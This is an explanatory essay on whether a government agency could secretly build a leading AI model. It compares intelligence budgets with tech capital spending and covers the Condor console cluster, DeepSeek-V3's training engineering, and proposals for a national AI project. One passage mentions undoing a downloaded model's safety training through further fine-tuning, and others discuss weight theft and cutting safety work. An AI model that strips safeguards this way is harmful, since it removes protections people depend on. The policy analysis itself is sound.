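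Experience with these computers would help an AI project less than it might seem. A common codebreaking job is to try every possible key. DES has 2⁵⁶ keys, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, and a thousand machines each testing a billion keys a second would try them all in about 20 hours. Each machine could work through its own list and would need to send a message only if it found the answer. The machines in a training run must exchange corrections after every step, 200 gigabytes at a time in the earlier example. Codebreakers can also wire a single test permanently into a chip. Hogan explains that such special-purpose processors are efficient because they keep many of their parts busy at once. However, a chip that only tests keys cannot do the decimal arithmetic that training requires.

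The NSA's Utah Data Center inspired the forum scenario about an NSA-built AI, but the agency built the center to store intercepted messages. That requires a lot of disk or tape, good indexes and enough computing power to search the messages. The agency could reuse such a site's land, power lines and cooling for an AI, and the intercepts might serve as training data. It would still have to buy the GPUs and the fast network between them, which are the expensive part.

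### What the secret budget would buy

The only detailed view of American intelligence spending comes from Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked thousands of classified NSA documents in 2013, including the 178-page summary of that fiscal year's budget request. West Hawaii Today's *Washington’s $52.6B ‘Black Budget’ exposed* (2013), a reprint of the Washington Post story, gives the NSA's share as $10.5 billion, while FAS's *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013) gives $10.8 billion. The government now publishes two totals a year, one for national intelligence, which covers the CIA and the NSA's strategic work, and one for military intelligence. For fiscal year 2026, the totals are $78.1 billion for national intelligence (ExecutiveGov, *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*) and $30.9 billion for military intelligence (Newsroom America, *Department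 of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program*, 2026).

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| National intelligence, 2013 request | 52.6 |
| of which CIA | 14.7 |
| of which NSA | 10.5–10.8 |
| of which the research programme that included quantum computing | 0.08 |
| National intelligence, 2026 | 78.1 |
| Military intelligence, 2026 | 30.9 |
| Planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | 720–740 |

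The companies' figure comes from *Follow the CAPEX*, in which the technology commentator Charles Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their own forecasts. The total was at least $640 billion in January, had reached $720–745 billion by July, and fell slightly in October.

The two intelligence programmes together received $109 billion (78.1 + 30.9). The middle of the four companies' planned spending range is $730 billion, about 6.7 times as much. At that rate the companies spend $2 billion a day, so in 55 days they spend as much as a year's American intelligence budget. Even Meta, which plans to spend the least, has raised its minimum to $135 billion, more than both programmes combined.

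The NSA's current budget is secret. If the agency still gets about a fifth of the national intelligence programme's budget, as in the 2013 request, it has roughly $16 billion a year, and the four companies spend about 46 times as much.

These ratios exaggerate how hard it would be to build a single model. The companies' capital spending includes Amazon's warehouses and many computers that serve customers, whereas an agency would need only one training cluster and the staff to use it. A $10 billion cluster would take 9% of the combined intelligence budget for one year, and a $100 billion cluster would take 92%. The smaller cluster would be painful but possible to fund, and the agencies have reportedly requested a similar amount, $9 billion, for AI chips.

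Most of the money also already has a use. According to the Pew Research Center, nearly half of the 2013 request was for collecting intelligence, more than $14 billion was for management, facilities and support, and a little over $6 billion each was for analysis and data processing. An agency could hide a few hundred million dollars a year in such a budget, and perhaps a few billion. To pay for a project of the largest scale, it would have to stop running satellites or listening posts, and the officials and allies who depend on them would notice.

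UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion*, relaying the trade publication Breaking Defense, notes that the published totals leave out some spending, such as some drone programmes whose main purpose is not gathering intelligence. The two programmes may also grow quickly, since the requests for 2027 come to about $132 billion. The armed forces as a whole have far more money than the intelligence agencies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion, nearly one and a half times the four companies' planned spending. A tenth of that would match the entire intelligence budget. The Pentagon could therefore afford a frontier project, but Congress would have to agree, and it has already earmarked the money for pay, ships and munitions.

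The companies may not keep up this pace. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's Russian-language report *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. If investors lost patience, an agency with a steady appropriation would look stronger by comparison, and it might even be able to buy the hardware cheaply.

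### Why a lead in cryptography may not carry over

Both cryptographic leads came from mathematics. GCHQ has credited three people with its discoveries, and Cocks called his paper a "note". The IBM team had ten members and some consultants. Biham and Shamir's work on a personal computer suggests that neither discovery needed a large machine. A government department could keep results like these secret just by not publishing a few papers.

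The agencies also had very little competition. Coppersmith recalls that the commercial need for cryptography became apparent only in the early 1970s, when a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Before that, a mathematician who wanted to work seriously on codes had little choice but to work for a government. Once academics began studying cryptography, they caught up with GCHQ's public-key work within a few years. But differential cryptanalysis stayed secret through more than a decade of open research, so even a large number of outside researchers will not uncover every secret quickly.

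AI research is far more crowded than cryptography was even in 1990. Universities publish constantly, several companies spend more than any intelligence service, and all of them are looking for the same improvements a secret group would seek.

Quantum computing is a closer parallel than cryptography, because it needs expensive hardware and has a large public field. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a mixture of 0 and 1. A big enough one could break RSA encryption, so the NSA wanted one. Rich and Gellman (2014), in *NSA seeks to build quantum computer*, found in Snowden's documents that this work was part of a $79.7 million research programme called Penetrating Hard Targets, which took less than 1% of the agency's budget. The NSA's goal for 2013 was complete control over two qubits, according to the leaked pages in The Washington Post's *Excerpts from the “black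 budget,” Volume 2, “Combined Cryptologic Program”* (2014). Breaking a code would take hundreds or thousands more. Rich and Gellman concluded that the NSA was no closer to success than civilian laboratories, and the agency seemed to regard itself as level with groups funded by the European Union and Switzerland. The NSA had no visible lead in a field central to its mission, despite its classified budget and shielded laboratories.

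A secret lead in AI would most plausibly come from a new method, such as mathematics that made training ten times cheaper. A handful of people might find one without anyone outside knowing, as Ellis and Cocks did in cryptography, but it would be harder to test. Cocks could check his system with pencil and paper, whereas many training ideas that work on a small model stop helping on a large one, and the only way to find out is by paying for large runs. A company that trains models all year gets many more chances to do this.

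### Pay and recruitment

The old online debates about recruitment lacked figures, but those now available support the sceptics. The maximum salary on the general American federal pay scale is just under $200,000 a year. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed the description, and such offers can only have gone to a few people, but a hundredth of that sum, $1 million, would still be about five times the federal maximum.

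The agencies have always attracted mathematicians mainly with interesting problems rather than money, and for a long time almost nobody else offered such problems. In AI, the most interesting problems tend to be where the largest clusters are, which at present is at the companies. The former cryptographer who believed in a lead of decades also thought that the NSA was still mainly recruiting pure mathematicians rather than the engineers and programmers who build AI systems. The agency is not short of people in general. The leaked budget listed nearly 35,000 employees in the programme that covers the NSA and the codebreaking branches of the armed forces.

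Security rules shrink the pool of candidates further. The 2013 budget included plans for a strict review of "high-risk, high-gain applicants and contractors", meaning young, unconventional programmers, such as Snowden, with the skills the NSA needed. An AI project would have to hire many such people and give them access to the model's weights, its most valuable secret. Contractors can pay more than the civil service, and DARPA got good work by letting researchers stay at their own institutions, but every outside team adds to the number of people who know about the project.

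### What stays classified

An agency could still have a secret lead. GCHQ kept Williamson's discovery secret for 23 years. If an agency made a comparable discovery about AI in 2015, it could keep it secret for just as long, until 2038. The lack of any known lead today is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The leaks do not settle the matter either. According to FAS, the Washington Post withheld about 90% of the budget book it received, so an AI project could have been in the unpublished pages. Even less is public for later years. ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) gives one total for all the agencies and rules out any further release of classified figures.

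The known cases are also a biased sample. GCHQ chose when to disclose its work, and an agency has little reason to publicise secret research that failed. There may be other leads that the public doesn't know about, and there are very probably other failures like NOMAD.

Outsiders can reason with some confidence only about cost. A dozen mathematicians with a better training method would cost a few million dollars a year, and outsiders could not detect them from any published figure. Building a cluster to match those of the largest companies would take most of the intelligence budget or a special appropriation from Congress.

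## Two clusters of bought hardware: the Air Force's Condor and DeepSeek's

An agency could get something useful without matching the largest companies' clusters, and two much cheaper machines show some of what bought hardware can do. In 2010 the US Air Force built one of the forty fastest computers in the world out of games consoles, servers and GPUs for about $2 million. In 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 GPUs to train a model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek is not a state agency, but like the Air Force it bought chips that others had designed for a wide market and made up for their weaknesses with software.

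People were already worrying about such clusters in the 1990s. Bohn (1998), in *WSJ article about clusters & nuclear proliferation*, told a mailing list of cluster builders about a front-page newspaper report that countries could link PCs to get the computing power to design nuclear weapons. They would no longer need to obtain a supercomputer illegally, as Russia had done with an IBM machine. An undergraduate had built one American cluster in two months for about a fifth of the price of a commercial alternative, and it ran several important programs about as fast as the IBM model. Rumours of export controls on such clusters had circulated on the list that June.

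However, a lack of computing power was never the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb. The United States designed its first ones with desk calculators and punched-card machines, and most of the effort went into making plutonium and enriched uranium. Cheap clusters therefore removed an obstacle that held back few states. An AI model needs no rare material, and computing is usually its largest expense, so a fall in the price of computing matters much more for AI.

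### A supercomputer made of consoles

The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, linked 336 PlayStation 3 consoles in a 2009 trial, then awarded a $663,000 contract in January 2010 for about 1,700 more, or about $390 each (Webster, 2010, *Air Force may suffer collateral damage from PS3 firmware update*). The full machine, the Condor Cluster, opened that December.

The Air Force's announcement, *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010), puts the number of consoles at 1,760. The engineers who built Condor, Barnell, Wu and Linderman (2013), count 1,716 in *Integration, Development and Performance of the 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)*. The consoles were in groups of 22, each managed by one of 78 ordinary servers with two Nvidia GPUs apiece. Together, the consoles and servers had a peak speed of about 500 trillion FLOP/s, with slightly more than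 half coming from the consoles.

Condor was cheap partly because console makers subsidized its hardware. Volkema and Khanna (2016), in *Scientific Computing Using Consumer Video-Gaming Hardware Devices*, explain that these companies sell consoles at a heavy discount, sometimes for less than they cost to make, and earn the money back on games. The Air Force wanted only the processors, so it got the discount without buying games. Mark Barnell, who ran the project, told Graham (2010), in *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input*, that the cheapest comparable supercomputers cost $50 million to $80 million. He also said that his team had chosen the hardware to suit particular applications, so the comparison overstates Condor's value as a general-purpose machine.

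One of Condor's two main jobs was to turn radar signals into pictures of city-sized areas, one a second. To form a picture, a computer works out how much each radar pulse contributes to each dot. Each dot can be computed separately, so the programmers could cut the picture into small squares and give each console a share. A console needed 32 megabytes of fresh data every 21 seconds, about 1% of what its network connection could carry. Condor also sharpened images of objects in space.

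Condor's other main job was AI research, including a program that read damaged text. The server cut a scanned page into single characters, and the consoles ran a simple neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain cells, that proposed likely letters for each one. The server then chose the words and sentences that fitted best. Condor could read about 20 pages a second, and Barnell claimed 99.9% accuracy even with 20 to 30% of the characters missing. Defense One's *PlayStations power Air Force's green supercomputer* (2010) points out that this would be useful to intelligence analysts working from fragments.

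### What held Condor back

Each console had only 256 megabytes of memory and a one-gigabit network connection. Linderman's *Architectural Considerations for a 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous HPC*, the laboratory's plan for the machine, marks both figures "(only)". The radar programmers had to shrink the pictures and the data to fit. The consoles also occasionally froze under heavy network traffic, and their arithmetic was imprecise. In one test their answers were accurate to about 10 binary digits, compared with 19 for an ordinary server processor.

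Programs also needed careful rewriting. The first attempt to tune the neural network for the console took twelve staff-weeks, after which the network ran at over 70% of peak speed. That is an excellent result for one small program, but it also shows how much work "hire programmers" might involve. *Integration, Development and Results of the 500 TeraFlop Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)* (Barnell, 2011) reports that Condor sustained a total of 272 trillion FLOP/s in tests of its separate parts, a little over half its peak. It also reports that in July 2011, by far the busiest month of that year up to then, users took up 7% of the computing time available for interactive work.

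Condor also depended on Sony letting console owners install Linux, a free operating system. At the end of March 2010, after the Air Force had placed its large order but before Condor opened, Sony removed that option through a software update to protect copyrighted games. The laboratory could ignore the update on consoles it already had, since it did not connect them to Sony's network. But a console sent to Sony for repair would return with the new software. Shacknews' *Sony's Removal of PS3 Linux Support Hurts Air Force* quotes a representative: "This will make it difficult to replace systems that break or fail."

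*Coprocessors* (2019) reports that IBM gave up developing the console's processor, the Cell, in late 2009, because its limits for high-end computing had quickly become obvious. The Air Force therefore placed its main order for consoles just after IBM, one of the Cell's designers, had stopped work on the chip. At $390 per console, this hardly mattered for a research machine that would last a few years. But a secret AI programme that was meant to grow would have had to start again with different chips and rewritten software.

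### Enough computing in 2010 for the breakthrough of 2012

Condor looks puny now, but in its own time it had more than enough power for the most important AI result of the period. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition competition with a neural network called AlexNet, and much of the field turned to deep learning as a result. AlexNet needed about 1.45 billion operations to classify a picture and about three times as many to learn from one, and it went through 1.2 million training pictures about 90 times:

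1.45 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

At peak speed Condor would have finished in 16 minutes. The Toronto group used two gaming cards and waited for five or six days.

The Air Force laboratory thus had a military budget, about 150 GPUs and an interest in neural networks two years before AlexNet, but it was using a different kind of network. AlexNet made the breakthrough with a better idea and about $1,000 worth of graphics cards. Unlike the laboratory, DARPA in the 1980s also had hardware that was far too weak, but premise 4, about knowing the method, fails in both cases.

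### How DeepSeek trained on restricted chips

By 2024 the method was widely known, and the hard part had become running it at scale. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that, to comply with American regulations, the H800's links to other GPUs in the same server run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The H800 is as fast as the H100 at the kind of arithmetic used in AI training.

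| | PlayStation 3 in Condor | H800 in DeepSeek's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,716 | 2,048 |
| Peak speed of each (FLOP/s) | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | about 2 × 10¹⁵, with 8-bit numbers |
| Memory of each | 256 megabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Connection to other machines, per second | 0.125 gigabytes | 50 gigabytes |

The H800 calculates more than 10,000 times as fast as the console (though with less precise numbers), but its connection to other machines is only 400 times as fast. This makes it harder to keep the H800 supplied with data, and most of DeepSeek's engineering dealt with that problem.

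V3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each word-piece and picks the eight with the highest scores. According to DeepSeek's technical report (2024), V3 has 671 billion weights, of which only 37 billion are active for any one word-piece. A conventional model of the same size, which uses every weight for every word-piece, would need about 18 times as much computing.

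The saving requires more data traffic, because the experts are spread across GPUs in eight servers. In every such layer, the data for each word-piece must travel to its experts and back. Without further measures, the GPUs would have spent about as long communicating as computing.

DeepSeek's first remedy was to limit each word-piece to experts on at most four servers. The data cross the slow network once per server, then travel to the experts over faster links inside it. Those links are about 3.2 times as fast, so the data can reach about three experts on each server in the time the slow network takes to deliver them there.

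DeepSeek hid most of the remaining delay with a scheduling method called DualPipe. The company divided the model's layers among 16 groups of GPUs, and each batch of text passed through the groups one after another. DualPipe fed batches in from both ends and paired them, so that a GPU worked on one batch while the data for the other were in transit.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saves memory and in theory doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, and if a single very large value sets the scale for thousands of others, the small ones lose their detail. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of values its own scale. For the data passing through the model, each group held 128 values. The H800 keeps only about 14 binary digits when it adds up many 8-bit products, and in one test the errors reached nearly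 2%. To reduce these errors, the engineers had the chip move its running total to a more precise circuit after every 128 additions. In trials on smaller models, the measured training error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

A mixture-of-experts model can also go wrong if a few experts get most of the work while the rest sit idle. To keep the load even, DeepSeek's software slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones after every training step.

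An agency could have bought the same or better GPUs, but the engineers would have been harder to get. DeepSeek's staff wrote their own training software from scratch and programmed parts of the chip at a level that most AI developers never work at. They had also tested the main features of the design on an earlier model, V2. But an imitator can read how they did it, because the report gives far more detail than the leading American companies publish. Premise 4 therefore seems much more likely to hold for a model of this standard than it was in 1983 or 2010, provided that premise 3, about hiring skilled people, also holds.

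### What $5.6 million did and did not buy

DeepSeek's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to the famous figure of $5.576 million. Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, notes that Meta's largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took 11 times as many GPU-hours to train on a similar amount of text and seemed no better.

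DeepSeek states that the $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and experiments on the design, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. On the rough assumption that each GPU costs $40,000 with its share of the servers and network, 2,048 of them cost $82 million. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that the company had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with High-Flyer, an associated investment firm. It puts DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million in operating costs. These are an outsider's estimates, and the companies also used the machines for financial trading and to answer users' questions. Still, developing V3 must have cost far more than $5.6 million.

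Some people doubted even the amount of computing. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checks it with the usual rule of thumb, counting only the active weights:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

where 14.8 trillion is the number of word-pieces in the training data. Divided by the GPU-hours, this means that each GPU sustained about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, puts this at around 23% of peak speed, on the assumption that DeepSeek had the slower of two versions of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* later named the faster version, so about 17% is more likely. Either is low enough to be believable.

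The breakdown of V3's training costs also bears on whether an agency would build such a model safely. Initial training on text took over 95% of the GPU-hours, and most of the rest went on teaching the model to handle longer documents. Further training to align V3 with human preferences and improve its abilities took 5,000 hours, or $10,000 worth. An agency that skipped this stage would have saved 0.2% of its computing and had a less useful model. Developers now spend far more on it, though much of the increase goes on making models better at reasoning. A state builder in a hurry might still cut safety work, because doing it properly takes staff and time, but in V3's case a shortage of GPUs would have been little reason to do so.

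### From Condor to the frontier

The same arithmetic shows how much computing power an agency's money would buy. The table uses Condor's peak speed and the speed DeepSeek's cluster achieved in practice.

| Training run | FLOP | Condor | DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 16 minutes | under 1 second |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 208 years | 57 days |
| A run about 150 times larger | 5 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 years | 24 years |

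At the speed it sustained in tests, Condor would need about 380 years to train V3. A single H800 training V3 did more arithmetic per second than all of Condor did in those tests. Condor also had too little memory to train V3 at all. V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, and all the consoles together had about 440. During training, a computer must also hold more precise copies of the weights, the corrections and some running averages. At roughly 12 bytes per weight, that comes to 8 terabytes, nearly three times the memory of Condor's consoles and servers combined.

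The last row is closer to what a state builder would need to compete. Estimates for the largest runs of 2025 are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the best models of 2026 probably took more. A run of that size at V3's efficiency would use 424 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $0.85 billion. To finish in 100 days, an agency would need about 177,000 H800s. It would need fewer GPUs if it used newer, faster ones, and twice as many if it managed only half of DeepSeek's efficiency.

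Rent is a poor guide to the cost of a secret project, though, because a cloud company would know who its customer was and what the machines were doing. At the same assumed price of $40,000 each, 177,000 GPUs would cost about $7 billion to buy, less than the American intelligence agencies' reported $9 billion request for AI chips. The GPUs would draw about 124 megawatts before cooling, whereas Condor drew a quarter of a megawatt. The project would need something like a small power station and would be difficult to hide from neighbours, electricity companies or foreign satellites.

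### Starting from published weights

An agency could avoid nearly all of this cost by downloading a model. DeepSeek published V3's weights, so anyone with a few servers could run V3 and train it further. Several companies have since released stronger open-weight models. Armed forces already adapt such models, and doing so can be quick and cheap. An agency could also undo a downloaded model's safety training with a small amount of further training.

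A developer that takes this shortcut starts late. DeepSeek's tests showed V3 to be about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out in May and June 2024. V3 came out in December, so by this comparison it was six or seven months behind. The gap depends a good deal on the test. V3 beat o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model designed for reasoning, on some mathematics problems but fell behind Claude on engineering tasks. The comparison also covers only released models, and a company may have a better one that it hasn't released.

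Published weights can give an agency a powerful AI quickly, but they don't put it ahead of anyone, because every other agency and company can download the same file. The original argument, however, is that the agency would be first. To take the lead, it would have to improve the model faster than the companies improve theirs, which would again take a large cluster and good researchers. Using published weights makes more sense for an agency that wants a useful tool, or one willing to start from a model's publicly known design and put all its effort into a secret improvement.

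### Training over scattered machines

A project that cannot hide one enormous site might try many small ones. It could even borrow computers over the internet, as Einstein@Home does to search for gravitational waves. That project has had more than 430,000 volunteers with over 7 million computers. According to Volkema and Khanna, its combined speed in 2016 was about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the peak of one H800 working with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, training V3 would have taken 47 years even without delays. The search for gravitational waves works well this way because, as with codebreaking and Condor's radar pictures, the computers seldom need to exchange data.

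Developers have found ways to make training a little more like that. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps and then exchanges only the total change, instead of averaging corrections after every step. In the earlier example of desktops on an office network, exchanging once every 500 steps would cut the time spent on exchanges from 25 years to 19 days. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. The public demonstrations up to 2025 also involved models far smaller than V3.

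The desktops would still be too slow and have too little memory. The technique is more useful to an organisation with several data centres. An agency might divide 177,000 GPUs among ten military bases. Each base would draw about 12 megawatts, which would attract less attention than a single site running all the GPUs. The agency would still have to buy all of them, and more people at more places would know about the project.

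### Are these GPUs still commodity hardware?

The PlayStation 3 was clearly commodity hardware, since anyone could buy one in a shop. Data-centre GPUs are also on open sale, but they fit the definition less well. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with US export rules, and a typical buyer orders thousands of GPUs through a manufacturer that knows who the buyer is.

Gaming cards remain the closest equivalent to the consoles. Volkema and Khanna compared a $649 gaming card with a $5,499 data-centre card and found that they were about equally good at 32-bit arithmetic. The expensive card was better at high-precision work and could correct errors in its memory. They tested only single cards and left clusters for later. Training large models depends most on two expensive features that gaming cards lack, a large memory and fast connections to other GPUs. An agency could save a great deal of money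 on gaming cards but lose the benefit because the cards would sit idle until data reached them.

Supply depends on very few companies, because Nvidia designs most of the GPUs used for AI training and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. They produce enough for the project imagined above. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had produced over a million of the H20, another reduced GPU for China, in nine months. At that rate, 177,000 would take about seven weeks. An American agency might have to wait behind companies that had ordered earlier, although the law allows the government to put defence orders first. With that priority, the agency could get its chips quickly, but it would have to tell the supplier that the order was for defence.

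A Chinese agency is in a different position, because its main rival can restrict what it buys. The American rules of October 2022 limited a chip's speed and the speed of its links. Nvidia kept the H800 legal by slowing the links, and DeepSeek's engineers showed that good software could largely compensate. In October 2023 the American government tightened the rules and stopped sales of the H800. Software can make better use of fewer chips but cannot replace 177,000 missing ones, so these controls probably hinder a frontier project much more than a model like V3.

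Premise 2 holds in the sense that an agency doesn't have to design its own computers, and the NSA's experience with NOMAD and THOTH suggests it would be unwise to try. The anonymous purchase in the original story is much less realistic. A few thousand GPUs could pass for an ordinary research order, as Condor's consoles did, but an order for 177,000 would need Nvidia's cooperation and, for a foreign buyer, the American government's permission.

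## Plans for a national AI project: scale, speed and secrecy

An American government that wanted a powerful AI could announce a national project, ask Congress for the money and bring in the AI companies, rather than order GPUs anonymously. People who propose this usually cite the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. A national project would give up much of the secrecy of an anonymous purchase, but it would get more money, hardware and staff than any one agency could gather by itself.

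### Three proposals

The best-known forecast is *The Project*, part of the series Situational Awareness, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, perhaps because an AI has helped novices make biological weapons or has hacked critical systems by itself. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. He thinks the government might work with the AI companies as it does with Boeing, rather than have the armed forces employ the researchers, and that the companies would merge their efforts "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

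Aschenbrenner reverses premise 6, which is that an agency would care less about safety than civilian developers do. He thinks competition could push companies to race ahead without enough care, while a single national project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to make its systems safe. He admits that he isn't confident a government would do this competently. His reasoning also depends on the lead being real, and he expects China to try to steal the weights, which would eliminate the lead if it succeeded.

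In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI. The program would rely on industry more than its name suggests, with companies building the AI and the government as their customer. The Commission wanted the government to give long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority to the supplies they needed.

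Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and security, spent a year studying how to set up a national project and how one could fail. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), it interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, researchers at leading AI companies, constitutional lawyers and people who had hacked for governments. The choice of interviewees reflects a concern about spies and saboteurs that Aschenbrenner shares. AI companies probably need help guarding against them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government assistance, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing a model's weights.

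### Control without ownership

The state need not build the AI itself. Governments tightly control the last steps towards a nuclear weapon, such as enriching uranium to weapons grade, and leave much of the rest of the nuclear industry to private firms. They could treat AI the same way. Companies would go on competing, officials would inspect their strongest models, and the state would take over only the most dangerous versions and uses. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing supports this arrangement quite well. Boeing built the B-29 bomber, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. It remained a private company and later used its experience with military aircraft to build airliners.

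However, the last step is harder to identify in AI than in nuclear engineering. A company that runs a nuclear power station needs another large plant before it can make a bomb. The same AI model might both answer customers' questions and find weaknesses in a power grid's software, and a thief would only have to copy the file containing its weights. A government that waits until a company has finished may therefore be too late to keep the model to itself. But it could guard the companies' buildings, vet their staff and test their models during training, which would be far cheaper than setting up a rival laboratory. The risk of theft is therefore a better reason for close government involvement than for government ownership.

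Secrecy would also make it harder to recruit. Aschenbrenner foresees extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave. Many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens who would struggle to get a clearance, and others would refuse to join. Physicists accepted similar restrictions at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, but that was during a world war, and some had fled the enemy they were working against. In peacetime, a project with these rules could lose the people it most needed, perhaps to foreign companies.

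Rivals who could not check how careful a secret project was might also assume the worst. Some strategists expect them to respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a national project, but warns that a careless or insecure one could damage national security more than the present arrangement. Her remedies include a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs, emergency pauses that technical staff could start themselves, and a protected channel for dissent. She points to CRITIC, an American system for sending the president intelligence about imminent threats, as a model for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This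 is decent evidence that a secret bureaucracy can pass on bad news quickly, but CRITIC carried news of threats from abroad, and managers may be less eager to forward a warning that their own model is dangerous.

### What the Manhattan Project took

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion at the prices of the time and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak.

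The US government was slow to start work on the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a possible bomb in 1939, yet the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to receive just $6,000 for his early experiments. British officials concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months. According to Situational Awareness, the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. The bomb took nearly six years from the date of Einstein's letter. An AI project might lose time similarly before getting a budget.

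Los Alamos received about 4% of the Manhattan Project's money. Most of the money went to plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced the uranium and plutonium, which companies such as DuPont built and ran under contract. So private firms did most of the work even in the standard example of a state building a decisive technology. An AI project would probably divide its budget similarly, with a small share for researchers and most of the rest for chips, buildings and power.

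As a share of the economy, the Manhattan Project's $2 billion cost in 1945 corresponds to about $270 billion today. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend nearly three times as much in 2026 alone. A national AI project could therefore match the Manhattan Project without being unusually expensive by the industry's current standards. The chance to use most of the country's AI chips for one purpose would set it apart from industry projects.

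### Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for Epoch AI that the United States could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and about 500 times the largest run known in July 2025, when they wrote. Their calculation assumes, but does not predict, that the government starts a project and pools the companies' AI computers. It also assumes spending at the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak (0.4%, or $122 billion a year today) or the Apollo moon programme at its peak (0.8%, or $244 billion).

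They made the estimate in two ways. The first starts from the money and takes the Apollo figure for three years. In 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 GPU bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Berg and Ho assume that:

- 80% of the budget goes on hardware;
- a dollar buys 30% more speed each year;
- 8-bit numbers double the speed;
- the GPUs manage 40% of their peak speed over a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

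Together these give

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

With the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the answer would be half as large.

The second method starts from the supply of chips. Berg and Ho value the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and project from Nvidia's sales trend that about $230 billion more will arrive each year. By the end of 2027, the total would equal 27 million H100s. They calculate that these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. At 40% of the H100's 8-bit speed, the figure is nearer 2 × 10²⁹, but either figure roughly agrees with the first method's.

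They put the power needed at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. They found 8.8 gigawatts of recently planned gas-fired generation due in 2027 and thought the government could have much of it built in one place. The equipment would cost about $8 billion, little enough for the project to pay extra for speed. They expected chips to run short before electricity did.

The power figure is the weakest part of the estimate. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million H100s and their cooling would need about 38 gigawatts, compared with the estimate of 7.4. Berg and Ho assume that chips become 40% more efficient each year, but this explains only part of the gap. They also appear to have cut the power figure to 40% because the GPUs run at only 40% of their peak arithmetic rate. But a GPU still uses substantial electricity while waiting for data. Without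 that cut, the project would need around 18 gigawatts, about twice the new gas capacity they identified, and might have to spread the run over several sites.

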